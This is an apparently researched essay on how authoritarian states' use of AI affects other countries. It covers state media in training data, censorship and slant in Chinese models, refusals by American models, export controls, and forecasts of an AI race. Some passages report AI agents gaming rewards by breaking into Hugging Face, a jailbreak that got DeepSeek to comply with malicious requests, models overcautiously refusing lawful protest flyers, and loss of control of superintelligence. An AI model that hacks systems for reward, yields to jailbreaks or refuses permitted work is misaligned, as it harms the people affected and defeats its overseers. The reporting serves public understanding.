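OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised state media. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially distinctive of state media, gave each model the first ten words, and counted how often it produced a near copy of the rest. Five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, so the models had probably seen the text in training. The percentages don't measure how much of the training data is propaganda, because the researchers picked phrases that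 models were likely to have memorised.

### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. Any Chinese text might make a model warmer towards China, so they trained separate versions on three kinds:

- news that the government had scripted
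- other news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same period
- ordinary Chinese web pages that didn't match the state-coordinated articles.

Every version then received the same English-language training in answering questions. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. If the extra Chinese text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked each version's answers as more favourable in about half of the comparisons.

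After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The two control texts also shifted answers in the government's favour, but less strongly. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still answered that it is autocratic.

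Some of the shift therefore comes from Chinese writing in general, and the scripted news adds to it. Censors have also shaped the ordinary web pages by removing much of the criticism that Chinese people would otherwise have posted, so the comparison may understate the government's total effect.

The experiment probably overstates the effect in another respect. The scripted articles came late in the model's training, and models tend to be influenced more by the text they are trained on last. Commercial developers mix such articles with far more text and then do much more work on how the model responds. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

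### The same question in Chinese and English

The retrained model favoured the Chinese government most when the questions were in Chinese. If commercial models have absorbed state media in the same way, their Chinese answers should also be more favourable than their English ones. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated each pair of answers into a single language, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable answer without knowing which language each was originally in. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions on other subjects.

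With AI models as judges, the share for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the larger gap. The pattern also held for questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These percentages measure how often one answer was warmer than the other, not how much warmer. A model that added one polite phrase to every Chinese answer could score close to 100%.

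The researchers have since repeated the work on newer models. *Model Audit*, a page on their project website, covers nine of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when used in Chinese. *Memorization Evidence*, on the same site, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state media phrases. Part of that increase may come from a change of method, since the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment.

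NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found a similar gap for factual claims. It tested 11 chatbots, most of them Western, on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts, and they did worse in Mandarin. NewsGuard attributes this to the heavy influence of state-sponsored content on Mandarin-language websites. Better training data wouldn't stop chatbots that search the web from finding propaganda when they look for an answer.

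OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so many of the people who get these answers live in Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Chinese communities elsewhere. They never chose to receive the Chinese government's version of events, and the answers don't include its source.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state media affects models in this way, the pattern should also appear outside China. The sixth study covers 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Finland, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in its own language compared with English. *Cross-National Audit*, the researchers' update, finds the same relationship in newer models.

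Ordinary differences between languages could produce some of this pattern. If people write more kindly about their country in their own language, Danish and Finnish should also produce favourable answers. But in the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were either similar to those in English or slightly more critical. English-language journalists may also be especially harsh about foreign dictators, which would make answers in other languages look kind by comparison. Waight and colleagues therefore replaced English with Spanish and then with Chinese, and the pattern remained. It didn't appear when they asked about the United States or China in the local languages, so those languages aren't more flattering about every government.

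Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more varied writing online, and a correlation across 37 countries can't separate the effect of media control from the effects of these other differences. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best fits all six. The case is strong for China, where they traced the same text from government scripts to training data, but for the other countries it rests mostly on the correlation.

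The choice of countries also limits what the study shows about effects on foreigners. Most speakers of these languages live under the government in question, so mainly its own citizens get the answers more favorable to it. An American chatbot then gives people in Turkmenistan a less independent view of their government than they might expect, but this is still a domestic effect of the government's propaganda, even though it passes through a foreign company.

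Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been "indirect and unintentional". Officials wrote for Chinese readers, and foreign companies collected the text. This still counts against the strict containment claim, but a government can script newspapers without AI, so the finding concerns propaganda more than the domestic use of AI. The researchers worry that governments will now flood the web with text on purpose, and language models can write such text for very little money.

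### Models built under Chinese content rules

China's regulation of its own AI companies is a more direct link. Since August 2023, generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines national unity or harms the country's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before release, and officials test whether the models handle sensitive questions acceptably. A company that trains a single model for everyone will also censor answers for foreigners, though the rules don't require it.

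Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, many of them on subjects that the government had censored elsewhere. The paper appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026 and covers models from 2023 and 2025. These are the results for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
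| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| Non-Chinese models | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

In one inaccurate answer, a Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. Another, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and described the government as managing the internet in accordance with the law. Refusals are easy to notice, but a reader who didn't already know the facts would have little reason to doubt either of these answers.

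Chinese models refused more than foreign models even when Pan and Xu asked in English, and the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much bigger than the gap between languages. On 30 less sensitive topics, the two groups were much more alike. These results are some evidence against the possibility that Chinese models refuse more because their training data is different or their developers have less money. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test that came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least. This suggests that regulation may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the difference.

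In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, set in Beijing and Shanghai, in Washington and Atlanta, or in two invented cities. They changed only the cities and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution can't explain this, because it would affect all three settings equally.

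The same models were less likely to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found the same pattern in China's censorship of social media, which tolerates much criticism but suppresses posts that could lead to collective action.

Liu and colleagues found weaker evidence that Chinese models are especially cautious about politics in general. The difference between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but labelling the models Chinese or American at random would produce a gap at least that large 24% of the time. Leaving out two permissive American models made the gap disappear.

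### From refusals to slanted answers

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, in six languages. They recorded refusals separately from answers that omitted or played down important facts, which a count of refusals alone would miss. They found some refusals and some omissions among models from every origin, mostly tailored to the audience in the developer's own country. This partly supports the containment claim, since a model that censors mainly for readers at home does less harm abroad.

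Models can omit information even when they have it. DeepSeek's R1 model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sensitive facts often appeared in the reasoning but were missing or reworded in the answer. Liu and colleagues saw Chinese models deflect more and refuse less when the request was in Chinese. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that interpret images.

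Newer Chinese models can be slanted in English too. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows only a small gap between its Chinese and English answers about China, because it favours Beijing in both. To compare models directly, *Cross-Model Audit*, another page by Waight and colleagues, uses a method that also works for ranking chess players:

chance that A's answer is judged more favourable than B's = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

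*Model Audit* puts the odds at about 40 to 1 that DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer would be more favourable than the average model's, a probability of about 98%. One of the two judges was an older DeepSeek model. The comparison leaves out every question that a model refused, so it measures slant separately from refusal.

The slant can extend to questions about other countries. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, found that DeepSeek V3.2 inserted Chinese government positions into answers about human rights in Estonia and press freedom in the United States. In a NewsGuard test reported by The Decoder, five Chinese models all gave answers that sided with Beijing over a disputed reef in the South China Sea and left out the Philippine position. A Filipino student who asks one of these models about the reef gets only China's account.

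The effect of such a model depends on what its user would have used otherwise. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, so for someone who would otherwise have used GPT-4o, all of DeepSeek's refusals are additional. But people seldom ask about Liu Xiaobo, and persuasion experiments have found that few users raise any given political topic. Pan and Xu were also refused travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao, so the restrictions sometimes affect people with no interest in politics.

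### Do the restrictions travel with the weights?

A Chinese company can censor a model in its weights, the numbers set during training, or with a separate filter on the service that people use to reach the model. Anyone who copies the model, for example to an American data centre, also copies the restrictions in its weights but not the filter.

Censorship can come from a model's weights or from the service that runs it. Both kinds exist, and several findings suggest that the weights matter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to other models through distillation, or training one model on another's output. Liu and colleagues found greater reluctance about China in the open-weight models they tested too, though they couldn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the service. A developer in Brazil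 who builds a product on a distilled model could therefore pass on Chinese restrictions without dealing with a Chinese company.

Retraining can remove at least some traces of state control from a model. Perplexity did this with a DeepSeek model, and other companies with the skill could do the same, but most have little reason to. A business that wants help with invoices won't pay to correct a model's answers about Taiwan, and it may not know they need correcting.

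### Foreign use of Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are spreading because they are cheap and good. When DeepSeek V4 came out, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judged it probably the best open model available, although it was only about as good as American models from six months earlier. Nobody has reliable figures for their total use abroad, because companies don't have to report running a downloaded model, and download counts don't show who used the files or for what.

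The Republican chairmen of two US House committees began an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). They are examining what it means for national security, cybersecurity and the economy when companies build these models into consumer platforms, business software and systems with access to sensitive information. House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the developers.

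An inquiry into risks doesn't show that harm has occurred. A Chinese model running on an American company's own servers doesn't send data to China by itself, unlike an app or online service that a Chinese company operates. Hidden flaws in the model's weights are possible and hard to rule out, but widespread use isn't evidence of them. The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models would embed the Communist Party's ideology and security weaknesses in foreign systems even if nobody in Beijing gave an order. The audits support the claim about ideology, but the security claim needs separate technical tests.

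China's domestic use of AI may also affect the quality of the models it releases. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that using AI in Chinese factories and logistics produces data that improves the models, according to The News. Police contracts helped Chinese facial recognition companies in a similar way, but nobody has measured this effect for language models.

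### American models under the same test

American companies face no law like China's, yet some of their models also seem to apply foreign governments' restrictions. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers five countries that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't. The researchers sent all requests in English from Australia, through cloud services based mainly in the United States.

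The models refused 34% of requests for a protest flyer or satirical poem about the restrictive countries and 14% of such requests about the others. Osmonbekov (2026) gives results for individual models in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for flyers against Xi Jinping and all five against the king of Thailand, but wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused four of the five requests for flyers against the Thai king, and often cited Thai law, which doesn't apply in Australia.

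The Oversight Board couldn't determine why the models refused. They may have learned from training data that such criticism is illegal, or their developers may have taught them to avoid putting users at risk. Caution would make sense for someone in Bangkok, but it doesn't help a Thai exile in Sydney who wants a flyer. It also isn't necessary, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. The exile is denied help because of a Thai law and an American company's choices, and no Thai use of AI is involved.

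American models are slanted too. Waight and colleagues cite earlier research in which models tended to favour the country where their developer is based. Most training text is in English, so people elsewhere get answers that depend heavily on what English speakers have written. English answers are therefore not a neutral standard for judging Chinese ones. In 2025 a change to xAI's Grok, which the company called unauthorised, made it bring up South Africa's racial politics, so one American company altered what people around the world read about another country without any government being involved.

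### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Foreign users also depend on the supplier's government for access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, anywhere in the world. The law firm calls the use of export controls on access to AI models unprecedented.

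Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers, including Americans, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The government cited national security but didn't publish the order. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

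The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use other models in the meantime, so the direct harm was probably modest. But it showed that one government could cut off users in every other country overnight, without consulting those countries' governments. Nothing connects the order to how the United States uses AI on its own population, so it illustrates national power more than spillover from domestic use. An authoritarian country that led in AI would have the same power over anyone who relied on its online services, and could use that power to punish a government that criticised it.

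Open weights protect users from this risk because no government can recall a file from someone else's computer. A company that wanted that protection in June 2026 would probably have chosen a Chinese model and accepted its answers about China.

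## Arguments and forecasts about more advanced AI

No state has yet held a large lead in advanced AI, so nobody can measure how such a lead would affect other countries. Forecasts rest on models, historical analogies and argument, and deserve less confidence than trade records or experiments.

Arguments and forecasts about more advanced AI are easier to judge if they start from the limits visible today. Governments that import surveillance systems often lack people who can run them, governments that copy a foreign method often can't carry it out, and most influence campaigns never find an audience. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could remove some of these limits but not others.

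### Surveillance that needs fewer people

The shortage of people to read and sort information seems the constraint most likely to disappear. Global Voices cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's point that even the KGB, the Soviet secret police, didn't have enough staff to read millions of reports every day. Most African states have collected phone, tax and bank records for decades, and AI could let officials search all of them in seconds. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) similarly contrasts AI surveillance with East Germany's, which relied on people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a "dramatic reduction" in the cost and labour of watching a population.

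This would make exported surveillance more useful to the governments that buy it. Some have relied on their supplier's staff, as Ugandan police reportedly did on Huawei's engineers, and an agent sold with the system could do much of that work. But an agent can't repair cameras, and it gets nothing to analyse from those that don't work. ProPakistani's *Broken Surveillance Cameras Put Safe City Project in Jeopardy* (2022) reported that 2,500 of the 7,678 cameras in Lahore's safe city system, about a third, didn't work, and that almost 1,000 facial recognition cameras were malfunctioning.

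Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that better models would solve even the sorting problem. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, and classifies 99% of people correctly. It catches nearly all ten, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 people. Only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a real threat. If the police check every alert, they lose the speed that made AI attractive. If they don't, they will harass thousands of harmless people and may turn them against the government.

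Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in arguing that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. The result depends on the 99% accuracy rate, and an agent could check the alerts by reading each flagged person's messages. If this second check were also 99% accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 100 false alarms would remain. In practice the two checks would share many mistakes, since both would use the same records. The paper's other reasons for doubt are stronger. People change how they talk and where they meet once they know the police are watching, and local officials distort data to please their superiors. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, likewise expects AI to reduce the Communist Party's need for police officers but not to make China's population predictable.

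Rulers also need people who will use force for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could free autocracies from this need, for instance through swarms of armed drones. Anthropic later made the same argument. Iran's regime still relies heavily on human enforcers. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that its AI-driven street cameras didn't stop women from defying the dress code, or millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

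Surveillance cameras didn't keep that regime in power, but AI weapons that carry out orders could protect a regime whose soldiers refuse to fire. A state that developed such weapons to police its own people could sell them abroad, as it now sells cameras. Rulers who can't rely on their armies would have the strongest reason to buy them.

More capable AI could also make each seller less important. If any government can download a model good enough to run its surveillance, governments have more alternatives to the leading state's products. Total repression could then rise even as the leading state adds less to it. The leading state would still add a lot if it kept its best systems closed and chose who could have them.

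### Copied methods and campaigns abroad

A government that copies another's methods needs officials who can turn them into a working institution, and AI agents could do part of those officials' work. If the leading state had trained an agent on its own police work, that agent could also pass on the state's practical knowledge.

Jeffrey Ding's research on earlier technologies suggests this would take longer than it sounds. In ChinAI, he describes an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. An interior ministry would have far more people to reorganise. Adoption is also a problem in China, where businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

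A reader replied that Ding is too dismissive of the possibility that AI will improve very quickly by helping to build its successors. Much depends on how far agents could do the reorganising themselves. One small team's experience is a reason to expect delays, but it can't show whether they would last months or decades.

Among operations abroad, the harassment of exiles could grow the most. It only requires finding critics, following what they write and threatening them in a language they understand, and it needs no audience. AI agents could do nearly all of this, so the size of a police force would no longer limit how many critics it could pursue. AI-assisted hacking has the same advantage.

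Mass persuasion still needs an audience, which a widely used assistant could provide. Amodei worries about a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape all their opinions. The eight-week experiment with a secretly persuasive chatbot found little effect, but it didn't test anything that capable or personal.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

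A state that leads in AI might not need customers, imitators or an audience to affect other countries, because it could simply become much richer than they are. Take a country that produces 20% of world output and grows 20% a year, while the rest of the world grows 3%. Its output starts at a quarter of everyone else's combined, and it reaches half of world output when the two are equal:

years = ln 4 ÷ ln(1.20 ÷ 1.03) ≈ 9

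The answer is very sensitive to both growth rates:

| Leader's annual growth | Growth elsewhere | Years until the leader produces half of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 9 |
| 20% | 10% | 16 |
| 20% | 15% | 33 |
| 8% | 3% | 29 |
| 6.8% | 3% | 38 |

Amodei suggests that AI may make sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year possible. The estimate from RAND, an American research organisation, is lower. In its model, which covers 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Adding that to 3% gives the growth rate in the last row of the table. The third row shows that even a very large boom wouldn't quickly make one country dominant if most of it spread to others.

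Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group in Oxford, makes a more radical argument. It begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people, combined with robots that do physical work. An economy could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. The essay illustrates this with a simplified equation:

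Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same everywhere. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60% of world output, another starts with 40%, and the two don't trade. By the time the smaller group has doubled its output, the larger one has quadrupled its own, and its share has risen to 75%. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a period of growth before the economy reaches physical limits. Forethought thinks the leader could produce more than 99% of world output by then.

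The argument needs some demanding assumptions:

- The leader, alone or with allies, must already produce more than half of world output. Otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter, but Forethought thinks AI could plausibly take it, or China if China led, past half.
- The leader must be willing to lose trade for a while. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the essay imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third.
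- The leader must stop its technology from spreading, even though its own companies would profit from selling it.

Forethought considers the last of these the most doubtful. Even if the United States led in AI, most of the world's factories and workers would still be elsewhere. American companies would compete to sell their AI's services to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany and might keep most of the gains.

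Domestic control could greatly affect a country's ability to block such sales. Forethought suggests that a small group that seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and economy could block them more easily than today's United States could. An authoritarian state that already used AI to supervise its companies and officials would have a similar advantage. This is the closest link between domestic use of AI and national power, but it is entirely theoretical.

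### How far the benefits would spread

The main reason to doubt a sudden lead is that earlier technologies Ding has studied, such as electricity, spread slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect slow-moving organisations and institutions to limit the pace of change. Slow change would give other countries time to copy the leader or buy from it. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) also considers it unlikely that the most advanced capabilities will stay exclusive for long, although it expects leading powers to keep an edge by continually refining their systems.

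Technology from the Industrial Revolution reached other countries, but poor countries can wait a very long time for their share of the benefits. According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per head in Britain was about five times that of Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today.

AI might also make secrets easier to keep. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that once AI systems do the research, there will be no human researchers who could leak it or be spies. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument depends on the AI systems themselves being hard to copy or hack, which is far from certain.

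### Why growth at home can alarm other countries

A government could use all of its new wealth at home and still change the military balance. In the first example, the leader's economy is about five times larger after nine years, while the other economies have grown by about 30%. Panickssery cites China's modest military spending, 1.7% of output, as a sign of restraint. If the leader keeps spending that share, its military budget also becomes about five times larger. A rival that started with the same budget would have to spend about four times its former share of output on its armed forces to keep up.

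The leader would also gain bargaining power. A country that produces half of the world's goods can threaten to stop trading because it would lose less than any single partner would. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect national power to depend increasingly on advanced chips, because AI agents running on them could replace skilled workers. A state with few chips might then have to accept the leader's terms to get access to more. Anthropic describes a milder version, in which Chinese data centres running cheap models spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence over those countries' markets.

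Other governments may react before any of this happens. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how rivals might respond to an American lead in AI. Rivals most fear a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one state get its way in everything and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI would provide one, but fear of it could still tempt rivals to start a preventive war. The paper cites research on how Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's work, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

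The state leading in AI might be satisfied with ruling its own country. China's record gives some support for this, and a regime that is afraid of its own people might prefer to use its new strength on them. Patell and Guest explain why other countries would struggle to rely on this restraint. A state's past behaviour shows how it acts when other countries can resist, and they might no longer be able to. Its leaders or their aims could also change, especially once domination became easy. A public promise wouldn't help much, because an aggressive state could make the same promise and break it after taking the lead. These problems apply to a democracy too, although elections and courts give outsiders more ways to see what its government is planning.

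Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states could deter a rival from trying to dominate them with AI by threatening to hack its project or, as a last resort, attack its data centres if it seemed close to succeeding. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident, because cyberattacks might not be enough and neither China nor the United States seems likely to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very rapidly.

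If the threat of sabotage works, it protects other countries from conquest. But the threat also means that a project intended for domestic use could lead to cross-border attacks, so it is weak support for the claim that the effects of domestic AI use stay inside one country.

### Accidents

An AI system can cause harm abroad even if its owners want nothing from foreigners. Developers train AI agents partly by rewarding measurable results, and agents sometimes earn the reward in ways nobody intended. If a government told an agent to make banned posts disappear from its citizens' screens, the agent could break into a foreign server and delete the posts for everyone. Rendall and colleagues argue that agents knowingly violate rules to gain rewards, citing a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

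Damage like this would refute even the permissive form of containment, since no foreign government would have chosen it. How often it happened would depend on how much freedom governments gave their agents and how well they isolated those agents from foreign networks. Censorship and policing carry this risk because the material a state wants to remove and the people it wants to find are often abroad.

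The most extreme accident would involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If its developers lost control of it, everyone could suffer, wherever it was built. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This figure reflects how worried experts are, not a measured risk, but it is too high to ignore.

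It isn't clear whether an authoritarian leader would have more AI accidents than a democratic one. *China won't win the AI race* argues that a party preoccupied with keeping power has a strong reason to stop any AI it can't control. The post offers some evidence that Beijing will accept slower progress for other goals. China has turned down American H200 chips to support its own chipmakers and publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. However, officials who fear punishment may hide serious problems from the party.

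Anthropic points to weaker safety practices at Chinese AI companies. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. An American government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the DeepSeek test concerns misuse by people rather than AI that acts on its own. Still, these are signs that a strong political motive for control doesn't automatically produce careful engineering.

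### Should democracies race to stay ahead?

Amodei argues that these dangers make it urgent to keep China from taking the lead. The same AI that let a dictatorship do without human enforcers could overpower other countries. Nuclear weapons might not protect them, because AI could help find submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. Defending against AI would require equally good AI, and other countries might never catch up with a leader whose AI helped build its successors. He fears the result could be "a global totalitarian dictatorship". Panickssery quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of competing with China, who puts it more bluntly: "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first."

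Amodei wants the United States to stop selling chips and chipmaking tools to China and to help democracies build stronger AI. He also wants strict limits on how democracies use it, and he lists democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, among the possible threats. In one of his scenarios, several powers have strong AI, none can defeat the others, and each represses its own people. Much of the harm would stay inside each power's borders, though smaller countries in its sphere of influence would still be at risk.

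*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei from the magazine Current Affairs, rejects the inference that a country that represses its own people is a danger to others. It argues that being authoritarian is "an internal characteristic" of a country, and that foreigners should ask whether the country is aggressive. This comes close to the containment claim. The distinction is sensible for judging the risk of invasion, and Amodei himself says that the Chinese people would suffer most. But it overlooks harm done without an invasion, such as threats against exiles and the sale of tools to other dictators.

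The reply is more persuasive about the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like preparations for attack and lead its rivals to arm. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that races might lose anyway, provoke a war, or, in its haste, cause everyone to lose control of superintelligence. They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials could come to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

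China may not be racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is trying to get there first, though they warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. Funding figures also suggest this. According to *China won't win the AI race*, private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, and the highest estimate the author found for Chinese government funding was $56 billion. These figures wouldn't include a secret programme, and China could change course quickly if its leaders decided that AI was about to become decisive.

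Advocates of a lead reply that it would make the world safer, because a country far ahead has room to slow down and test its systems. Anthropic wants to extend the American lead from several months to between 12 and 24 months. It argues that a close race would pressure companies to release models without proper safety checks. Ding isn't convinced that a big lead makes a country more cautious. The leading country has to choose to use its advantage to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

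*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to attack before anyone gets it, and losing control of it would be catastrophic. The paper concludes that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

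Whether a country does better by racing can depend on its risk of losing control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that joint restraint is worth 4 to each side, winning safely is worth 5, and either falling behind or losing control is worth 0. If a country that races alone has no chance of losing control, it gets 5 instead of 4, so it races. If the chance is above 20%, restraint is better as long as the other side also holds back. At 30%, for example, racing alone is worth only 3.5 on average.

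Trust still matters above that point. If a race is worth 1 to each side, a country facing a 30% risk should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Inspections and shared safety research could therefore be valuable even between governments that dislike each other, while an agreement that nobody could verify might collapse.

Some safety measures don't require this trust. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed safety laws would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. If American companies can train models ten times bigger than China's best, they could still train models about 9.8 times bigger under such laws. Fear of an authoritarian lead is therefore a weak reason to skip basic precautions. But the estimate covers fairly light regulation. Pausing work on more powerful systems for a year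 or more is a much harder choice, because the leader could lose its place.
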